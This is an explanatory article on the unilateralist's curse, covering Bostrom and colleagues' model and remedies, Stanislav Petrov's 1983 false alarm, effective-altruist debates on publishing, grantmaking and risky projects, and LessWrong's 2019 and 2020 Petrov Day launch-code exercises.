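# The unilateralist's curse as a norm in effective altruism and on LessWrong, and the Petrov Day exercise

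## The argument against acting alone, and the story of Stanislav Petrov

The unilateralist's curse is a problem for groups whose members all mean well. When each member can act alone in a way that affects everyone, the person who most overrates the action decides for the whole group, so harmful actions go ahead more often than they should. Two overlapping communities turned this argument into a rule of conduct. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good, and its main discussion site is the EA Forum. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, and the main site of the rationalist community. Rationalists observe Petrov Day on 26 September in memory of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who reported a missile warning as a false alarm. From 2019, LessWrong's staff marked the day by giving selected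 users the means to take down the site's front page.

### The model

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), sets out the same model with a few more cases. One case is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though plenty of people could have brought some in. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, partly for the hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. His decision alone was enough, however many other landowners had thought it a bad idea or had never considered it.

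The argument against acting alone comes from auctions. Bidders each estimate what an item is worth, the highest estimate wins, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. In the unilateralist's curse, the bidders are altruists and the purchase is an action that any one of them can take on behalf of all.

Suppose N people are considering the same action, whose true value to everyone is V. Nobody knows V. Each person forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, independent of everyone else's error, and acts if her own estimate comes out above zero. When V is negative, anyone who acts is making a mistake. Call the chance of that mistake p for a single person. She holds back with probability 1 − p, all N of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one acts is therefore:

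P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person wrongly acts only if her error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts rises to 58% with five people and 82% with ten, even though each person's judgement is no worse.

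The curse seems at odds with the familiar idea that crowds judge well. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, implies that the average judgement of a large group of reasonably competent people tends to be close to the truth. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, but point out that the highest estimate of an action's value tends to lie further above the truth as the group grows. When anyone can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether the action is taken.

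The result depends on several assumptions. The agents share a goal, so the excess of bad actions comes only from error, not selfishness. Their errors are independent. If all ten people relied on the same mistaken report, they would err together and the figure would fall back towards 16%. They do not consult one another, and each acts on her raw estimate without considering what the others' silence might mean. Finally, the action is hard to undo, although this condition matters less than the others. Bostrom and colleagues say that irreversibility makes the curse worse, but a milder form remains without it, since people waste effort reversing mistakes, may notice the harm late, and can end up in a tug-of-war.

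If the action is good (V is positive), having many people able to take it helps, because somebody probably will even if a few are too timid. The opposite problem arises when one person can block something that needs everybody's agreement. A single veto can stop a resolution at the UN Security Council, so the most pessimistic member with a veto decides, and good proposals fail too often.

### The principle of conformity

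Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. Someone acting for the common good in a situation like this should become less willing to act alone, to the point where, if everyone did the same, the group would act neither too often nor too rarely. They offer three ways to do this but admit it is unclear whether the principle would have done good had people followed it throughout history.

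The most obvious way to avoid the curse is for the agents to talk. They pool their evidence and reasons, and ideally this resolves their disagreement, though people who have shared everything may still disagree. Agents can do this when they can find each other, have time to confer, and can safely share what they know. Sharing is often unsafe in the cases that worry people most. If the question is whether to publish something dangerous, telling every potential publisher about it may already do the damage. Bostrom calls a risk that comes from spreading true information an information hazard.

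An agent who cannot talk to the others can still correct her own threshold for acting. Sensible bidders at an auction do something similar when they lower their bids to reflect what the item is probably worth if everyone else valued it less. An altruist can imagine that her decision is decisive, which means that all the others considered the same action and declined. Their refusals are evidence against the action, so she should revise her estimate of its value before acting.

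Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a case where good and bad actions are equally common, and their values are spread around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. In the earlier example, where the true value is −1, at least one of four people acting on raw estimates goes ahead about half the time. If each applies the higher threshold, that falls to about 9%. The higher threshold also slightly lowers the chance that somebody takes an action worth +1, from nearly 100% to about 94%.

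This correction needs no communication, but it does need a decent guess at how many others could act and how error-prone they are. The three authors doubt that people can usually manage the calculation. But the correction shows that groups don't inevitably suffer the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people often mistakenly talk as if the curse afflicts all agents, when agents who allow for it can avoid much of the harm.

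The remaining approach is to keep one's own opinion but let a group rule decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Their toy example is a rule that only the tallest person may decide. The rule is arbitrary, but with five people and a true value of −1, it lowers the chance of a mistaken action from 58% to 16%, because only one person's errors matter. A majority vote lowers it to about 3%, because three of the five would have to be wrong at once.

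More sensible rules depend on the circumstances. People can defer to laws or professional customs that already restrain acting alone. If they have none but can communicate, they can create some, as American molecular biologists did when they paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and agreed guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. If they cannot communicate, each can estimate how a vote would go and act only if she expects a majority in favour. This imagined vote works best for someone who knows she is at the optimistic end of the group.

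Bostrom and colleagues leave open the question of who should get a vote, real or imagined, but they raise two problems with counting only those able to act. Doing so leaves out everyone else the action would affect. It may also bias the result, since some people will have considered the idea early on, disliked it, and never acquired the means to carry it out.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

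Rationalists had chosen Petrov as their example of restraint several years before the working paper appeared. The best recent account of the incident is in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Podvig, who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, relied largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist.

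Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer that night at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A false alarm was especially dangerous that month because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. Shortly after midnight, the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and the alert changed from a launch to a missile strike. Petrov's duty was to check the warning and pass his assessment to his superiors. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that, under the protocol, he was supposed to rely on the computer readouts, which rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

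Podvig lists three reasons Petrov had to doubt the alert: a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, a real one would not consist of a handful of missiles, and the satellite system had been in full service only since the previous December and had a record of false alarms. The crew also could not see any launch on the satellite images. A case study by the think tank Chatham House adds that Petrov had no confirmation from radar, and that he was suspicious because the alert had the system's top reliability rating, which he doubted it could reach under those conditions. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds at 50-50. He told the BBC that he knew he was right only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

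Petrov reported his own judgement of the alarm to his superiors, although popular versions of the story often have him keeping the alarm from them. The BBC article says he decided not to report the launches, but a few paragraphs later it describes his call to headquarters. According to Podvig, the computers had already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it.

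Petrov also had no missile to launch or withhold. He reported to the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, which were themselves under the political leadership. According to Podvig, the top level would at most have responded to such an alarm by issuing a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a launch order but does not order a launch. The Soviet procedure was then to wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig concludes that the danger has been somewhat exaggerated, and that others would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. Chatham House, by contrast, holds that the incident could very easily have led to nuclear war. Podvig's case looks stronger, because it rests on how the command system worked, and because earlier false alarms, in 1978 and 1979, had not set off the launch procedure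 either. Still, Petrov had to decide without knowing how the people above him would react.

Sunlight had caused the false alarm. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of light towards the sensors. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over mistakes in the logbook, and he said nothing in public for ten years.

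### From a blog post to a red button

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality who later founded LessWrong, named the anniversary in *9/26 is Petrov Day* (2007), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that asked readers to take a minute "to not destroy the world". He described Petrov as acting more alone than Podvig did. In the post, the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning, and Petrov acted solely on his belief that the Americans would not attack with five missiles. A commenter soon pointed out that Petrov had other grounds for his decision. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who later co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, also commented. Sandberg doubted that a full nuclear war would have ended civilisation. Bostrom said he was sending Petrov a small donation and wondered whether people pay too little attention to those who prevent disasters by not pressing a button.

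For some years the day was little more than this post. Then Jim Babcock wrote a ceremony for small groups to hold at home, and people have performed it since 2014. According to LessWrong's *Petrov Day*, the ceremony is meant to make catastrophic risk "emotionally salient" by setting it in history. Guests pass round a booklet and read aloud by candlelight. *Petrov Day Ceremony* (Austin Less Wrong Ritual Working Group, 2023) is a later version in which they light candles for fire, language, writing, science, industry and computing, and hear Petrov's story. They also hold up two more candles that stay unlit, one for a flourishing future and one for an empty one.

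Petrov Day gatherings began using a button in 2016. Arnold (2016), in *Petrov Day*, a message to a mailing list about rationalist rituals, reported that several groups had tried it that year. Andrew Rettek had earlier suggested a big red button, and the LessWrong user Vaniver had since thought of a consequence for pressing it. At a single gathering, pressing the button ended the party. Two gatherings could also pair up, in which case pressing it ended the other group's party after a two-minute countdown, which gave that group time to retaliate. Arnold liked the mixture of fun and menace and thought it could help the holiday spread, but he worried that people might take up the button and celebrate the day without thinking much about the risks it was about.

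Stricter hosts told their guests to go home in silence if anyone pressed the button. The Boston event left that version out in some years, partly because people had gone to a lot of trouble to attend. By 2018 a website could link houses, and that September groups in Seattle and Oxford shared an online button, with a cake at stake in each place. Someone in Seattle pressed it as a joke after the countdown there showed that the game was over, but Oxford's countdown had not quite reached zero. The Oxford group lost its cake and decided to burn it.

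## How the curse became advice on funding, publishing and risky projects

The unilateralist's curse began as a philosophical argument, and over the next decade effective altruists turned it into advice about their own decisions. The entry on the curse in the EA Wiki, the EA Forum's reference work, summarizes the philosophers' remedies in one sentence. Its reading list includes an article about a virology experiment, an essay about hard-to-reverse decisions, and a collection of short forum posts, Zhang (2020), *Framing issues with the unilateralist's curse*.

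### Publishing dangerous information

The virology experiment was the synthesis of horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) traced how the news came out. David Evans, who led the work, described it at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016. Tonix, a drug company, put out a press release the following March, and *Science* brought the story to a wide readership in July. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

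A month later, Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the curse. He imagined 100 scientists, one of whom pursues research that none of them should. None of them has to be reckless. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, at least one will do so 63% of the time. The same arithmetic helps authors looking for a journal, because they need only one acceptance. But journals reject papers for many reasons, so the two rejections don't prove that the editors thought this paper too dangerous.

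The horsepox synthesis only partly fits the model. The curse requires an action that does more harm than good, and specialists disagreed about whether this one did. Critics said the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would keep it out of reach of some would-be attackers. The model also assumes that everyone is acting for the common good. One stated aim of the experiment was a new smallpox vaccine, and DiEuliis and colleagues note that a successful vaccine could benefit from American incentives involving faster regulatory review. A company with that prospect may go ahead for reasons other than an honest misjudgement, and a norm for altruists wouldn't address those reasons.

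In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues had mentioned a precedent for group restraint. After two studies raised fears about biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for material that others could misuse and to seek outside advice about it. Such an agreement does little if authors can publish in a journal that hasn't joined.

In March 2020, LessWrong had to decide how far this kind of caution should extend. As the coronavirus spread, two users posted a critique of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. David Manheim objected in the comments that they had recognised a possible harm, judged it small enough, and published without consulting anyone. Someone also asked the site's staff to delete the post.

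Ben Pace, an administrator of the site, explained his refusal in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (2020). He said that people working on biological catastrophes agree on suppressing designs for pathogens that could kill millions and weaknesses that an adversary could exploit now. If someone posted their best guess at how to build a pathogen that could kill 1% or more of humanity, he would move the post back to its author's drafts, talk to the author, and introduce them to people who had thought about the problem. The author could still publish elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks high in search results and Pace did not want the material there.

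Pace put criticism of a health agency in a different category. He granted that people might die if the post led readers to ignore later quarantine advice. But he thought readers also needed to know how far to trust the CDC, and that the agency was most likely to improve during a crisis. He compared the post to the early work of GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose criticism might have cost some life-saving charities money but directed donors to much better ones.

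He also denied that the authors had acted unilaterally in any worrying sense, saying this was not a case where 95% of people thought the post harmful and 5% disagreed. He gave no evidence of what most people thought. He cited the previous September's Petrov Day exercise as evidence that the site's users could restrain themselves. One commenter replied that the complaint had been about standards, since the post contained factual errors and told uninformed readers they would be better off ignoring the CDC.

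Writing about the same dispute, Zack M. Davis said in *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2020) that he sometimes suspected people of invoking the curse to justify censorship that really protected some group's power. He pointed out that moderation has the single-veto problem too, because if any one of several reviewers can stop a post, they will block too many harmless ones. A commenter answered that the reviewers can vote, so this is no reason to give up reviewing.

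Davis also suggested that karma, the score built from users' votes, might be an adequate check, since readers would quickly vote down a post that most of them thought harmful. This works for small harms that build up slowly, but it fails when the damage happens at once, as when somebody posts a person's home address. It can also fail when only experts recognise the danger.

Discussion later moved to AI. LessWrong's index of posts on *Information Hazards* includes Vanessa Kosoy's September 2020 call for an AI infohazard policy and the internal policy that Conjecture, an AI safety company, posted in July 2022.

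### Funding what others have turned down

Grant applicants, like authors, need only one yes, so a bad project may get its money from whichever funder most overrates it.

Other funders' refusals are also evidence. Suppose half of all projects deserve funding, and each funder judges a project correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. A project that one funder likes has an 80% chance of being good. If that funder learns that another has turned it down, the two opinions cancel out and the chance falls to 50%. After three refusals it is about 6%, but a funder who never asks about them will still believe it is 80%.

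*Select examples of adverse selection*, an EA Forum post by a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, describes cases of adverse selection in funding, where the projects still looking for money tend to be worse than average because other funders have already assessed and rejected many of them. Some donors told one of the fund's managers that they had backed projects because they were confident the fund would do so too, but more slowly. The fund had already rejected some of those projects. In another case, the grantmaker asked a different funder why it had refused an applicant, and learned of serious doubts about the project leader's competence in a sensitive field.

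The grantmaker anonymised these examples, altering details and sometimes merging cases, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The fund usually rejected projects because the expected results did not justify the cost, not because it feared harm. When another donor funds one of those projects, the main loss is money.

Funders could avoid much of this by publishing their reasons, but the post explains why they often don't. Some reasons depend on private information, and a public rejection can hurt the applicant and discourage others from applying. Other funders may also copy a subjective judgement.

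Little has been published about what grantmakers do instead, and much of it is advice. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) tells new grantmakers to ask whether a project could get money elsewhere. If it could, the grantmaker's decision matters only when everyone else has said no, and some of them may know something the grantmaker doesn't. He suggests checking with them, but warns that some of their thinking may be secret or take too long to explain. He says many of his points come from reasoning, not experience.

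In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave selected outsiders, called regrantors, budgets from which to recommend grants. It screened their recommendations centrally, mainly for risk of harm, conflicts of interest, and fit with its charitable purpose. One enthusiastic regrantor could therefore get an unusual project funded, as long as it did not look dangerous. Funders have also discussed sharing comments on applicants through common channels, but people hesitate to write down personal criticism that many others will read. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* noted that coordination depends on how much funders talk to one another as well as on how many there are.

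Checking takes time and can stop good projects. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund once held off on funding an applicant to look into minor concerns, and soon found that another funder had already paid, apparently without the same checks. None of the concerns turned out to matter.

A commenter from Manifund, a funding platform, doubted that the problem deserved much effort, because investors in very young companies expect most to fail and worry more about missing the rare big success. Another commenter objected that such an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do harm. The first commenter replied with invented numbers. If one project in 100 gains 1,000 units of value, four lose 100 each and the rest do nothing, then funding them all gains 600. If two gain 1,000 each and three lose 1,000 each, funding them all loses 1,000. The commenter thought the best projects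 were probably much better than the worst were bad. Neither side had data to settle the question, and the answer probably differs between a research stipend and a public campaign.

### Starting projects and speaking for a cause

Advice about new projects depends heavily on whether people can undo them. In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) discuss steps that would be easier for the EA movement to take than to reverse, such as allying with a political party, growing large, or relaxing its standards of honesty. They define a decision's reversibility as the inverse of the direct cost of returning to the earlier state. People who are unsure whether such a step is wise often do better to wait if they expect to learn more. But waiting is pointless if they can't learn anything, and a large enough expected benefit can justify an irreversible step.

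Irreversible steps don't always involve the curse. A single organisation probably could not make the whole movement grow if the rest resisted, but a small group could ruin the movement's reputation for honesty. Schubert and Garfinkel think irreversibility and the curse compound each other in cases like the second, because a few people can commit everyone to something permanent.

They also describe a similar danger that builds up over time. If a movement repeatedly has the chance to take an irreversible step, and the probability that it does so each time never falls below some minimum, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. A 2% chance each year comes to 64% over 50 years. The formula is the same as for the curse, with years in place of people.

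Writers on the EA Forum usually add that someone with a bold idea should ask how many others could have tried it and find out why they didn't. Effective altruists also encourage people to notice promising projects and do them, which conflicts somewhat with this advice.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the advice to people who want to protect AI systems that may have morally important mental states. In its example, ten organisations share a goal, and each judges a difficult question correctly 90% of the time. They must decide whether to make the treatment of AI systems a national political issue now or wait until the science is better. If waiting is right, there is still about a 65% chance that at least one organisation will make it a political issue for all ten.

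The post suggests that each organisation look for flaws in its own plan and then ask the others to look too. If this cut each one's error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance that nobody acted wrongly would rise to about 74%. Requiring a second organisation's agreement before any could start would do about as well, even with error rates still at 10%, because at least two of the ten would be wrong only about 26% of the time. The post acknowledges that two mistaken organisations could still start a harmful campaign together.

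Much of the advice is about timing. An organisation that would be the first to launch a campaign has reason to suspect that the campaign is too early, and more reason the further ahead of the others it would be. Organisations can also bargain. If one wants to start a movement for AI rights, another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would damage its own, they may both prefer to drop their plans and do slower technical work instead.

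All of this is a thought experiment, and the post reports no campaign that went wrong in this way. The post also allows acting alone when the possible harm is minor and easy to reverse, or when the person acting bears the downsides and everyone shares the benefits.

### The case for mavericks

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, rejects conformity as a general rule. Its best evidence is that Bostrom and colleagues admit their principle does not clearly pass a "backtest" on history, since much of what is now seen as progress came from dissidents whom existing institutions tried to suppress. The post adds the examples of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and even Stanislav Petrov, whom Petrov Day honours. It argues that social pressure and the risk of losing funding or going to prison already discourage people from acting alone, and that another rule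 against it would slow progress further.

In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues call it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did damage. The curse may also have offset excessive deference to authority among scholars in the past. Or humanity may have been lucky. The many successes of science would then be less impressive than they look, because they could all be winnings from a single large bet on innovation.

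If luck explains the record, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting excessive deference, removing the curse helps only where that deference has faded. The three philosophers suspect it has faded in science, which now rewards originality, but they accept that correcting one bias and leaving the other could make things worse. This concession matters for the norm because the model can't show whether a particular community is too bold or too timid.

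Another reply in the comments on the LessWrong post was that new technology makes mistakes more permanent. Past inventors mostly affected only when an invention appeared, since somebody else would soon have built a machine gun. But a future invention might end human history. A sceptic answered that people in every age could have said the same.

The other reply was that the famous mavericks did not share their opponents' goals. Galileo and the Church valued different things, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Effective altruists fit the model better because they came together around a shared idea of doing good. This reply is fair, but people who share an outlook also tend to read the same arguments and trust the same experts, so their mistakes are less likely to be independent.

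### When the advice follows from the model

Another commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* explained why this matters for counting dissenters. Suppose 90% of a population take their view on a question from one guru, while the other 10% follow many different teachers and all disagree with him. The guru's followers are the majority, but they supply only one independent opinion. In the funding example, three refusals cut a project's chance of being good to 6%. If all three funders had relied on the same referee, their refusals would count as one and the chance would be 50%. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that they should form their own opinions but consult a range of opinions before doing anything important.

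Someone deciding whether to act alone also needs to know why the others haven't acted. Their inaction is strong evidence against acting if they considered the idea and judged it harmful, but it is no evidence if they couldn't have acted or hadn't thought of the idea. Inaction is harder to interpret in a community that already has a strong norm against acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows why, using the example of a group of scientists who are each deciding whether to write up a dangerous discovery. One of them favours publishing but stays silent, taking the others' silence as a sign that they are against it. If all of them reason this way, they all stay silent whatever they privately think, so their silence is not evidence of their views.

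In the stable solution, those who favour publication go ahead only some of the time, and less often in larger groups. The chance of a mistaken publication then levels off as the group grows, whereas with naive agents it approaches 100%. Majority vote still does far better, bringing the chance of error close to zero, so even people who already allow for the curse have reason to consult others.

It is not clear how many people take the curse into account. The same post cites jury experiments in which individuals broadly followed the strategic logic, and a study of federal auctions in which firms bid quite rationally. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* cites evidence that people in policy, AI research, medicine and law reason in ways that bring the curse about. Both could be right, because firms that bid repeatedly have money at stake and can learn from overpaying, while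 an altruist may face a particular decision only once.

The answer can also depend on whom one consults. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. In an imagined vote, the officials with access to the documents would have opposed the leak, but a majority might have supported it if the American public had also voted. Consulting only insiders can also strengthen a group that is already powerful. The philosophers give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, whose failure to cooperate would be good for everyone else.

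Finally, other safeguards may already make extra caution unnecessary. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that many institutions benefit from individual overconfidence. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Most start-ups fail, yet society gains from having people try. He would keep the extra caution for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous need it because ordinary scientific review did not develop to deal with small chances of catastrophe. Products that a large technology company can release to huge numbers of people at once also need it, because regulators may struggle to remove a popular but harmful product afterwards. Small companies have less reason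 to worry, because regulators can more easily step in later.

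## The first two launch-code exercises, 2019 and 2020

Just after midnight on 26 September 2019, Ben Pace emailed a personal launch code to each of 125 LessWrong users. Anyone who pressed a new red button on the site's front page and entered a valid code would take that page down for 24 hours, though the rest of the site would keep working. Local groups had been running button games for three years, usually with a party or a cake at stake. Pace tied his version to the unilateralist's curse, and his email asked recipients to practise "the virtue of not taking unilateralist action".

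Pace had chosen the code holders quickly, two days before. He mostly left out people he didn't really know, along with a few he expected to press the button, such as someone who had once said they would. The list covered 53% of the hundred-odd users who had more than 1,000 karma and had logged in during the past month. Pace still thought the group was representative, but at best it represented the site's established users, without some of those most likely to press the button. He promised to publish the name of anyone who submitted a code, so the holders had to consider their reputations as well as the argument.

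In the announcement, Pace argued that technology is making it easier for small groups to do great damage, and that some will do it in good faith. One of his examples was the language model GPT-2. OpenAI at first released only a weaker version because it worried about malicious use, a decision discussed in the LessWrong post *the hacker learns to trust*. Pace wrote that other people had built and released similarly powerful models within six months. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues said they wanted others to be able to build on their copy, and noted that OpenAI's strategy of delay relied on such models being hard to replicate. Pace didn't think any of this was catastrophic, but he worried about the same kind of honest disagreement over something more dangerous.

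His other example was the physicist Niels Bohr. In Pace's account, Bohr tried in the 1940s to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to give Russia the instructions for the atomic bomb, because he believed sharing the science would prevent an arms race. Churchill refused. Pace expected that people who make powerful discoveries in the coming decades, unlike Bohr, will not need anyone's permission. GPT-2 fits the unilateralist's curse more closely, since any one of several groups could have released a copy on its own.

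### The page stays up

Nobody took the page down. The next day, Pace reported in *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) that 102 logged-in users had pressed the button and 18 of them had then submitted a code, but none of the 18 had a real one.

The 102 presses mean little, because the button sat in the middle of the page with no explanation beside it and people could hit it by accident. Of the 18 who submitted codes, 11 had no karma, and several had typed something in before finding out what the button did. A few seem to have made accounts for the exercise, including one called bomb_presser, who tried eight zeros. Paul Crowley, who had a real code, posted a fake one on Facebook as if it were his. Two people tried it, and one left off the last character.

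Pace had said he would name everyone who made an attempt. His colleagues objected, and he came to agree that many of these people hadn't known they were risking public shame. He would still have named anyone who succeeded.

The figure of 125 overstates how many people could act. One holder found the email in a spam folder after the deadline. Said Achmiz, a regular user, suspected that others had been too busy to visit the site or lacked time to arrange a trade or blackmail, and he suggested sending the codes a week ahead next time. On the other hand, one holder shared a code with everyone at a small ceremony at home, and none of the guests used it.

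In the one attempt at blackmail, a user named after a villain from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel claimed to have a code and threatened to use it at 9 p.m. unless Yudkowsky promised a sequel chapter. During his house's ceremony, Pace kept glancing at a laptop that reloaded the front page every minute.

### Kaufman's offer

Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist with a real code, made a more serious proposal, asking in the comments whether anyone would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation in exchange for the code. When a reader asked how much he wanted, he suggested $1,672, citing it as GiveWell's best guess at the cost of saving a life. He wrote that releasing the code would do some harm, but "not so much that it's better for someone to die".

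Kaufman required the donor to give money they would otherwise have spent on themselves. He said he would wait two hours before accepting and would withdraw if two other holders told him the trade was a bad one. One holder soon replied that the group was trying to build a norm against destroying the world and that Kaufman was blithely defecting against it. A second said only that the trade was bad. Kaufman withdrew but left open the possibility of a wider poll.

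Some of the hostility came from a few people who misread his offer as a threat to use the code unless somebody paid. Others understood the offer and still objected. Raymond Arnold, who by then worked on the site, thought it dangerous to let "a life is at stake" settle arguments, because a life is always at stake and few people can live that way. He preferred to set a budget for charity and feel no pressure beyond it. Another code holder imagined people who could launch a powerful AI system and fear that less trustworthy rivals will launch theirs first. The holder argued that they too would have compelling reasons to press a button and ought to be able to refrain.

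A third holder noted that Kaufman's reasoning applied equally to a 10% chance of saving a life, which would lower the price to $167.20. Whether the trade was worthwhile also depended on the harm of a failed exercise, and estimates of that varied widely. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the break-even donation between $500 and $20,000. Another commenter thought the trade very unlikely to be worthwhile below $10,000 but very likely worthwhile at $1 million. A third person would have refused $100 million, on the grounds that a failed exercise would very slightly raise the chance of human extinction.

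The unilateralist's curse applies when estimates differ this much. If every holder could sell a code on their own judgement, the one who valued the group's trust least would decide for everyone. One holder joked that a buyer could surely shop around and find a code for half a life, or $836.

Shah proposed the standard remedy, in which people would say whether they thought the trade was good and Kaufman would follow the majority. He also noticed that Kaufman's own safeguard had the opposite fault, because after one objection any other holder could stop the trade alone. If the trade were good and each of 40 holders who read the offer had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, at least two would object about 60% of the time.

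Shah's broader complaint was that people seemed to be ruling out any unilateral action that was open to dispute, which would bias the group towards doing nothing. He said the skill to practise was acting alone only if the action still looked good after correcting for the curse. This is closer to the proposal by Bostrom and colleagues, who raised the threshold for acting but did not forbid it. One critic replied that musicians wouldn't agree to play badly at every dress rehearsal just because it wasn't the real show. Shah said that would depend on the upside. He didn't think a sale that most people supported would damage trust much, because it would show that the group could make a decision together.

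Kaufman handled the offer much as the philosophers advise. He stated his reasons in public, gave the others time to reply, and stopped when they objected. The person who had asked about the price later said they had planned to offer the code to somebody else on the same terms, and would not have used it even if nobody accepted.

### Was it the curse at all?

A commenter on *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* argued that the exercise had little to do with the unilateralist's curse. Pressing the button did only harm, the commenter said, so nobody could honestly overestimate the value of pressing it, and anyone who enjoyed pressing it out of spite would be a troll. Participants also couldn't practise choosing well without a real dilemma. The commenter suggested adding a real benefit by letting anyone who entered a valid code stay anonymous and direct $10,000 of LessWrong's money to one of ten effective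 charities.

Oliver Habryka, who ran the site with Pace and Arnold, replied that the temptation had been real. Some holders wanted to see what would happen, and others, like Kaufman, saw the code as something to sell. He doubted that anyone had been 90% sure the page would survive. He thought that even pressing a button for a laugh could count as acting for the public good, if the presser believed that everyone would enjoy it. He also saw no reason to keep selfish motives out of the exercise, since people have them in real situations too, and they make the problem worse. He was open to adding a reward of perhaps $500 to a charity of the presser's choice. Another commenter disliked that idea because it would make the day a test of whether people cared more about symbolism than about saving lives.

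Habryka showed that the exercise was hard, but not that it tested the unilateralist's curse. The exercise did test whether 125 people could all hold back, because the chance that somebody presses the button rises with the number of people who can, whatever their motives. But the philosophers' advice to discount one's own optimism is irrelevant to a prankster. Apart from Kaufman's offer, the 2019 exercise gave participants little occasion to use that advice.

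Another commenter worried that success would create a false sense of security, because people who can leave one kind of button alone may not be able to leave another. The reply was that some people in the community ignored warnings and went ahead with harmful projects, that it was worth having an example of restraint to point to, and that some users would probably hold real power over AI within a decade. Pace hoped for a tradition in which hundreds of people left the button alone every year.

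### The page goes down

Pace (2020), in *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020*, said that he had sent codes to 270 users, more than twice as many as in 2019, and that many more of them were pseudonymous or strangers to him. About 140 had high karma, and he felt able to judge their character. Another 80 or so had low karma, but he knew them too. He knew the remaining 50 less well, and spent about five hours reading their writing on the site. He favoured people who used their real names, since they had more reputation to lose.

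The button now had a label that explained what it did and warned that using it was not anonymous. In his 2019 email, Pace had told code holders that the exercise was a chance to show themselves "capable and trustworthy", but in 2020 he called it a chance "to not destroy LessWrong".

Chris Leong, a longstanding user, received a code and asked on LessWrong and Facebook whether he should use it. One Facebook friend told him to take the site down. Another said that an outage would do little harm but also bring him little benefit. The second friend then created a LessWrong account called petrov_day_admin_account and told Leong in a private message that he was one of 30 users chosen for a second part of the experiment, and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within half an hour and 20 within six hours. The message was time-stamped 11:26. Leong entered his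 code at 11:33 (4:33 a.m. in California), and the front page went down for 24 hours.

Leong might have caught several clues. The real codes had come from Pace's own account, by email as well as by private message. The new message demanded a quick response from 20 people at an hour when most American users were asleep. The friend had also sent it to Habryka and Arnold, either of whom could have exposed it had they been awake. Leong wrote afterwards that he had noticed the unfamiliar account but the message felt genuine. He considered contacting the moderators but assumed they were in bed.

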